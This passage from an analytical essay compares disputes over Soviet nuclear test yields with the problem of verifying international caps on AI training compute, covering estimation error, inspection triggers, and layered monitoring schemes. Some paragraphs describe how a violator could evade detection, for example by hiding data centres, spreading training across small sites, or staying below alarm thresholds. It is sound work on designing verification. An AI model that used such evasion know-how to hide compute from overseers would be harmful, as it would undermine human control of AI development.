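The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow about tests that seemed too large. Ronald Reagan made the charge public in a report to Congress in January 1984 (Reagan Library, 1984). He called the evidence "ambiguous" and said his administration had reached no definitive conclusion, but found that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. He repeated the charge in December 1985, according to *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), and his administration was still making it in 1988.

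Estimates of the same explosion's yield could differ by more than a factor of two. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put the Soviet test of 14 September 1980 at between 320 and 640 kilotons. Sykes and colleagues later calculated 150 kilotons.

Critics of the Soviet Union distrusted the bias correction. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation in 1984, objected that the Carter administration had introduced the correction after some tests appeared to be around 300 kilotons, and that the correction made those tests look legal. It added that within a year, Soviet tests again seemed to be about twice the limit.

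The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk did rise, from about 5.8 to 6.2, so yields roughly tripled regardless of the bias. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones would have been around 470 kilotons, but the later ones could instead have been at the limit and the earlier ones only about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment offered the innocent explanation that the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from its Arctic site.

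It also pointed out that a government hiding violations would have been unlikely to offer to let American scientists calibrate the site, since calibration would also correct the estimates of past tests. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had central estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. The overall pattern was what they would expect if both countries were testing up to the limit and complying with it.

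US agencies never agreed on whether to charge the Soviet Union with a violation. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that they split three to three in 1987, when he was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the defence secretary thought a violation was probable, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviet Union with a likely violation. According to Hafemeister, the disagreement was essentially about the bias, and the value in use was still much too low ten years after the first correction.

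### Whether a factor of two was good enough

The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two error in yield estimates. They reasoned that the United States would detect a sustained series of tests above the limit, and that a single undetected test would bring the Soviet Union little military benefit. Both countries also had almost two years between the treaty's signing and its start date to test larger weapons. The United States used that time to test weapons at two to seven times the limit, which gave it enough data to certify its next generation of warheads. It assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

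The two governments also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, because weapon designers could not predict yields exactly. Either side could still ask for consultations about such breaches. The understanding did not define "slight". The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a monitor would need an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation was likely. That threshold is suitable for a calibrated site, where 4% to 9% of tests at the limit would be wrongly judged violations. With P waves alone, the share would be 25% to 30%.

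By 1987 the Reagan administration considered the error too large for any treaty. In a message to the Senate (Reagan Library, 1987), Reagan called the uncertainty "unacceptable" and asked that ratification depend on measurements at the test site, with a target accuracy of about 30%. Robert Barker, a Defense Department official, argued that violations had become more valuable because most Soviet long-range missiles now carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, so an occasional test at 300 to 450 kilotons would matter. His concern about 300 kilotons was reasonable, since a test of that size would have escaped being identified as a violation 38% of the time, compared with only 7% for a test at 450 kilotons.

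He explained the error less well. He told senators that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300. The 95% applies to the whole range from 75 to 300 kilotons, and the chance that the true yield is above 300 is only 2.5%. The head of the arms control agency went further in 1988. Asked to justify the charge of a likely violation, he answered that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. That uncertainty was a reason to want better measurements, but it was not evidence of a violation.

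van der Vink and Paine believe that officials exaggerated the problem to delay a complete ban on testing. They had a stake in the matter, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But they also cite a former Reagan official who wrote in 1988 that some in the government welcomed the delay.

Accuracy to within a factor of two was adequate in 1974, but by the late 1980s the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for its preferred instrument.

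### Measurement at the test site

That instrument was CORRTEX, a cable in a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. According to van der Vink and Paine, a one-metre error in the distance between the device and the cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods at a calibrated site would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

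In 1988 the two governments tested both approaches in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140 from a distance. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading below 187 kilotons is not suspicious, but the Soviet news agency TASS reported the CORRTEX result as an American violation.

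In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test on 14 September, very close to the on-site measurements. Their error factor of 1.28 at 68% confidence is equivalent to k = 1.5. The test was the first independent check of the corrected estimates at the Soviet site, and the estimates passed it, although one explosion could not prove how accurate the method was.

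The US government dropped the charge of likely violations from its compliance report in 1990. A new protocol that year added measurements at the test site and inspections to seismic monitoring, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) attributes the ratification to the success of the joint experiment.

The Senate had delayed ratifying the original treaty partly because yield estimates were too uncertain, but the two countries were to exchange yields from calibration tests only after ratification. Some experts doubted that unverified Soviet figures would have helped. The 1988 measurements avoided this problem because American scientists made them on Soviet soil.

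### How far the comparison with compute holds

Seismologists estimated the yields of nuclear tests much more accurately than outsiders can now estimate the compute used in most training runs. Even with P waves alone, their error factor was 1.8, compared with 3 for a well-documented model and 10 or more for most closed ones. The chance of detecting a violation at twice the limit was 62% with P waves alone, and is 27% for a training run estimated with an error factor of 3. Only estimates of a data centre's power are comparably accurate, with an error factor of about 1.5.

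Seismologists also knew when a test had taken place. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the period, calls it "easy" to detect and identify explosions at the 150-kiloton limit, and describes only the estimate of yield as contentious. A training run sends no signal around the world, so people monitoring compute have to discover the run before they can estimate its size.

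Monitoring small explosions is a closer match to searching for AI sites. The Office of Technology Assessment thought existing methods could monitor a 10-kiloton limit well. Below that, a violator might muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Below one or two kilotons, it might be impossible to tell a muffled test from the many small earthquakes and industrial blasts. The search for AI sites has the same difficulty below about 10 MW.

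The closest parallel to the bias between test sites is the improvement in algorithms. Estimates of compute from benchmark scores are calibrated on older models, much as American seismologists calibrated their yield estimates on Nevada tests. The estimates are too high for newer models, which need less compute to reach the same scores. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a calibration one year out of date gives estimates three times too high. That is about as large as the uncorrected error for Soviet tests, and it would be largest for the most efficient developers.

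This bias is harder to correct than the seismic one because a calibration for AI models soon goes out of date. The rock under Semipalatinsk stayed the same, so scientists could study it for years and use measurements from one explosion to improve the estimates of all the earlier ones. Disputes over AI compute could also be harder to settle than those over Soviet tests. Evernden and Marsh could use seismic-wave arrival times that the Soviet Union published in its earthquake bulletins, whereas a laboratory accused of breaking a compute cap could credit its scores to secret algorithms that no outsider could examine.

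Surface waves revealed the seismic bias because they bypassed the hot rock. Estimating compute from the size of the data centre could similarly reveal bias in benchmark estimates, since it doesn't depend on the algorithms. But if benchmark estimates have an error factor of about 4 and data-centre estimates one of 2.7, random error alone could make the two differ by a factor of five for a single model. With 33 models, the number of Soviet tests that Evernden and Marsh compared, the average difference would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.35, and a threefold bias would be obvious. Nobody has independent estimates of both kinds for nearly that many recent models.

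The argument that a factor of two was tolerable also applies poorly to AI training. Nixon and Ford could accept that a test might escape detection because one extra test would do little for the Soviet arsenal. But a single training run above a cap may produce a complete model, which its developer can copy and use as often as it likes.

The Office of Technology Assessment recommended starting with a limit on nuclear tests that monitors could already verify and lowering it as they gained experience. Parties to a compute treaty may not be able to wait for that experience, because they would have to lower the cap as algorithms improved, whether or not anyone had learned to verify the lower figure.

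## Open-source estimates as a trigger for inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over nuclear test yields only after they had agreed on measurements at the test sites. Parties to a compute treaty could agree to inspections from the start. They could use open-source estimates to choose whom to inspect, since an estimate may be good enough for that even if it is too uncertain to support an accusation. Inspectors with access to chips and records would then decide whether anyone had broken the treaty.

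The IAEA already does something similar with satellite images, which it routinely uses to check what states report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance, six include challenge inspections (which a party can demand when it suspects a violation), and five include both.

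### Six layers and where open sources fit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes what inspectors and their instruments could check when thousands of high-end chips are used over several months. Companies would first declare confidentially which large clusters they own and what they used them for. A verifier would then check that the declared work took place and followed the rules, that the declared clusters were used for nothing else, and that no large clusters were left undeclared.

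Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all four jobs alone.

| Layer | What the verifier would use | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Signed records that the chips make of their own work | Severe unsolved security problems; may require new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Needs development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
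| Sensors | Power readings, plus reruns of random pieces of declared work | Needs development, but could work with existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from employees | Needs little preparation |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted communications and hacking | In use for other treaties |

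Baker and colleagues set no date for the first three layers, which depend on progress in research, and expect that violators could get around them until that progress is made. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special monitoring hardware in data centres and one jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. Their conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

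Ordinary inspections could begin sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, although they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Neither scheme relies much on open sources. Harack and colleagues think satellites and other methods a state can use alone reveal roughly what another state is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power, but not its computations. Baker and colleagues list open-source information and satellite images among 15 supplementary methods, which are either too narrow to do any of the four jobs or clearly possible to evade. They would use these two methods to pick suspect sites for inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly suggests open-source intelligence might work against rule-breakers who don't hide their activity.

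Even evadable detection methods can make cheating riskier, because a violator needs help to hide. Baker and colleagues give the example of a violator that builds a data centre underwater so that satellites can't see it. The violator might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, and the company's employees could reveal the project.

### Why a trigger can tolerate larger errors

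With k = 3 and an alarm line high enough to keep false alarms at 5%, a monitor catches only 27% of runs at twice the threshold (T). If an alarm leads only to an inspection, the monitor can set the line at T. The table shows how often it would then flag runs of different sizes.

| True size of the run | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of T | 5% | 22% | 30% |
| Half of T | 15% | 31% | 37% |
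| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × T | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 × T | 95% | 78% | 70% |

With k = 3, the monitor flags most violators and few developers who stay well below the limit. With k = 31, it flags a violator at twice the limit only slightly more often than a developer exactly at the limit, so choosing developers at random would work almost as well.

Now suppose that inspectors can read a flagged developer's records and work out its compute with an error factor of 1.3, about the accuracy the European Commission asks of developers. They declare a violation only if their figure is above 1.5 × T. They would reach that verdict for 96% of the runs they examined at 2 × T, and for about 0.5% of those at T. With k = 3 in the first stage, the overall probabilities are

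violator at 2 × T: 0.85 × 0.96 ≈ 0.82

compliant developer at T: 0.50 × 0.0055 ≈ 0.003.

The next table applies both approaches to the earlier example of 50 compliant runs at the threshold and one violator at twice the threshold.

| | Estimate alone | Estimate, then inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inspections | 0 | about 26 |
| Chance of catching the violator | 27% | 82% |
| Expected false accusations | 2.5 | 0.14 |

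The monitor is more likely to detect a violation and makes fewer false accusations, and it could not achieve both by moving the alarm line. The gain depends on the records being genuine, the errors in the two stages being independent, and the monitor noticing the run at all. If it notices only half of such runs, the detection probability falls from 82% to 41%.

Adding inspections to the estimate strengthens deterrence. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses a standard condition from computer security: verification deters cheating when the chance of detection times the violator's loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. That loss would have to be 3.7 times the expected gain with the estimate alone, but only 1.2 times with inspections.

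### How many inspections this takes

Twenty-six inspections a year is a small number for an international agency. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. But an agency with that much capacity could also check all 51 runs in the example, about twice as many, and would not need the estimates.

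Estimates save more work when most developers keep a margin. Suppose that of the 50 compliant runs, ten are at the threshold, 15 at half of it and 25 at a third. With k = 3, the monitor would expect

10 × 0.50 + 15 × 0.15 + 25 × 0.05 = 8.5

inspections of compliant developers, and would still flag the violator 85% of the time. With k = 10, it would expect about 15 such inspections and flag the violator 69% of the time.

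Estimates are also useful when a treaty limits the number of inspections. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). If a compute monitor could inspect only seven of the 51 runs, and all the compliant runs were at the threshold, then with k = 3 the seven runs with the highest estimates would include the violator about 47% of the time, compared with 14% for seven chosen at random. With three inspections, the figures are 29% and 6%.

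A search for small hidden sites needs far more visits. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a violator in the United States that spreads one training run over 130 sites, each behind the electricity meter of a larger business. There are 235,000 possible hosts, but inspectors need to find only one of the sites to expose the network. The sampling formula used earlier for chips gives about 5,400 random visits for a 95% chance of finding one, or 2,700 a year over the two years Parshall allows. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

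Training sites with their own meters are easier to pick out because they draw nearly the same power day and night. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kW, Parshall found only six with such a flat profile. A utility in British Columbia has already used this kind of trigger to find cannabis growers, who were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used roughly as much power as one with 16 H100s. The utility located them by comparing readings from power lines and meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

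Readings from meters and power lines are not open-source information, and a foreign monitor could use them only if the government shared them unaltered.

### What declarations add

Even if a treaty allows large data centres, a photograph of one can contradict an owner who has declared a small one. Suppose a site holds 100,000 H100e and its owner declares 50,000. A monitor with an error factor of 1.5 would question any estimate above 75,000, and would catch the false declaration 88% of the time while questioning 5% of honest owners. With an error factor of 2, as in the chip count for Huawei's Horinger site, it would catch the false declaration half the time.

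Declaring only the total compute of a run would add little. A violator at twice the threshold could report a figure just below it, and the monitor would still have to rely on comparing its own estimate with the threshold. Declarations should therefore include the site, the number of chips, the dates and the size of the model, since outsiders can check some of these separately.

For example, a developer might declare a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 H100s over 130 days, which implies 40% utilisation. If satellite images showed that the site had opened only 60 days before the model's release, the chips would have needed 87% utilisation to do the declared work. The developer probably used other chips too, or trained somewhere else. The monitor can ask about this without an accurate estimate of the total compute.

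A treaty can also make it a violation in itself to file a false declaration or to refuse to answer questions about a declaration. Inspectors then don't have to prove what the chips computed.

### Combining independent sources

If several sources could each reveal the same violation, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one reveals it is

detection = 1 − (miss rate 1 × miss rate 2 × miss rate 3 …).

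Suppose satellite images would reveal a hidden site half the time, electricity records half the time, and insiders 30% of the time. At least one of the three would reveal it 83% of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7). False alarms add up in the same way. If each source wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, and a single flag leads to an inspection, inspectors would visit 14% of innocent sites. That could be acceptable for a list of 50 sites, but with a million buildings the monitor would have to wait until two sources flagged the same building.

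The formula does not hold when sources share a weakness. A site inside a large factory that already has heavy cooling equipment and uses a lot of electricity could go unnoticed in both images and power records for the same reason. If those two sources always failed together, the combined detection probability would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%.

Open sources are especially likely to share errors, because databases, news reports and analysts often repeat the same company announcement. If three estimates each have a 50% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one does is 88% only if they are independent. If all three rest on the same announcement, the chance is still 50%.

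Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, and some would strengthen others. For example, a state would need engineers to tamper with monitoring equipment, who might reveal it. The developers of GPT-4 and Gemini listed 85 and 712 core contributors respectively, so a large project has many potential informants. But a government that used a small, closely watched team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and espionage at once. Automation could also reduce the number of people who know about a project.

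The miss rates of different detection methods can be multiplied together only if the methods look for the same kind of violation. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at declared sites but only 40% of hidden sites, a sensible violator would build a hidden site. The overall detection probability would then be close to 40%, however many methods monitored the declared sites.

### How past treaties divided the work

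Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used inspectors from an international organisation in 5%. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation in about 47% of cases. These counts show what negotiators wrote into the treaties but don't measure how well the arrangements worked.

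The treaties call a state's own satellites, seismic stations and signals intelligence its "national technical means". Ten clauses prohibit interference with these means and seven prohibit concealment from them, and all 17 are in bilateral treaties. These clauses didn't replace inspectors. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles protected satellite surveillance and also let thirty American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, where they watched every truck that left.

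A compute treaty among many states would therefore need both international inspectors and protection for surveillance by outsiders, which is an unusual combination. A ban on concealing data centres from satellites would help civilian researchers too, since they use similar images. It would also let a monitor that found a deliberately disguised site charge its owner with a violation before knowing what the chips were being used for.

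Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services and send inspectors to investigate anomalies. It might struggle to recruit inspectors, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Whether states would let inspectors in

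A state could reasonably object to opening a secret facility because of an estimate with a threefold error. In the example with 26 inspections, only 3% of flagged runs belong to the violator. The access that reassures a rival can also reveal how quickly the state could mobilise its chips and which sites support its military. Daley describes a vicious circle in which states restrict access because they fear spying, and their rivals demand more access because doubts remain.

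An open-source estimate could first trigger something less intrusive than an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence should first ask for clarification, then investigate the specific site or activity, and only then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown. Many false alarms would presumably end at the first step, when a developer explained its figures.

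States seldom demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally, because a demand amounts to an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly above an agreed level would lead to an inspection without any state having to accuse another. But a violator who knows the level can try to keep its visible activity just below it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some verification methods and keeping others secret.

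The parties could also treat a refused inspection as evidence of a violation, but that evidence is weaker if compliant states often refuse. If the violator always refuses and 5% of flagged compliant developers do, about 40% of refusals come from the violator. If 20% of the compliant ones refuse, the share drops to 15%. A treaty that made inspections short, routine and confidential would give compliant states less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence.

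Each of these steps takes time, and Colossus 2 could reach 10^27 FLOP in 26 days. Daley warns that a system that detects a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Growth in computing power makes the delay more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI and finds that, as compute grows, a secret project catches up with the frozen frontier sooner and leaves rivals less time to respond.

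Estimates based on benchmarks come too late to stop a training run, but estimates of data centres can come much earlier because construction takes months. A monitor could use these earlier estimates to arrange an inspection before a large site opens.

### Whether total compute is the right thing to check

Cankaya argues that checking total training compute would not be enough to stop covert development or use of AI. Governments may want rules that are hard to verify from total compute, such as a requirement to run only approved models or a ban on certain uses. Cankaya therefore proposes network taps that capture evidence of every piece of work. The developer would keep the confidential records and give the verifier only a cryptographic fingerprint of each. The verifier could later demand a random selection of the records and check that they matched their fingerprints.

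Parties to a treaty that caps training compute have to check the total, because that is what they agreed to limit. It is harder to decide whether such a cap is worth having. Daley defends training compute as a warning sign for the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination that others can notice before the model is finished. But reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run, so Daley doesn't regard training compute as a permanent substitute for measuring capability.

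Cankaya's criticism is weaker when estimates are used to trigger inspections than when they are used to decide whether a state has violated the treaty. To trigger an inspection, an estimate of total compute only has to direct inspectors to the right developer, and they can then check whatever the treaty limits. But the estimate can't direct them there if the violation leaves total compute unchanged. Cankaya considers the hardest case to be a state that secretly uses an approved model for a banned purpose, which the size of the training run would not reveal.

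### Telling a violation from ordinary business

Inspectors who reach a suspect site may still not know whether they have found a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. If the owner says the chips spent the year serving customers, inspectors can't disprove that by counting chips.

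The inspectors would have to compare the computing the chips could have done with the uses the owner declared. Power readings help, but Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and how engineers set it up. To narrow that range, inspectors would need to examine the work itself and rerun parts of it, which could expose the developer's most valuable secrets.

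Daley wants inspection systems that reveal whether a party has complied and as little else as possible, and that let the inspected party check what the inspectors took away. In Daley's view, it is still conjecture that this could work against a hostile state. Success would depend largely on the same technical layers that Baker and colleagues consider unready.

Until those layers exist, inspections would work best for limits on hardware, because an owner who exceeds such a limit can't excuse it by showing that the hardware is used lawfully. To check a limit on training compute, inspectors would have to rely more on company records and on what employees were willing to tell them.
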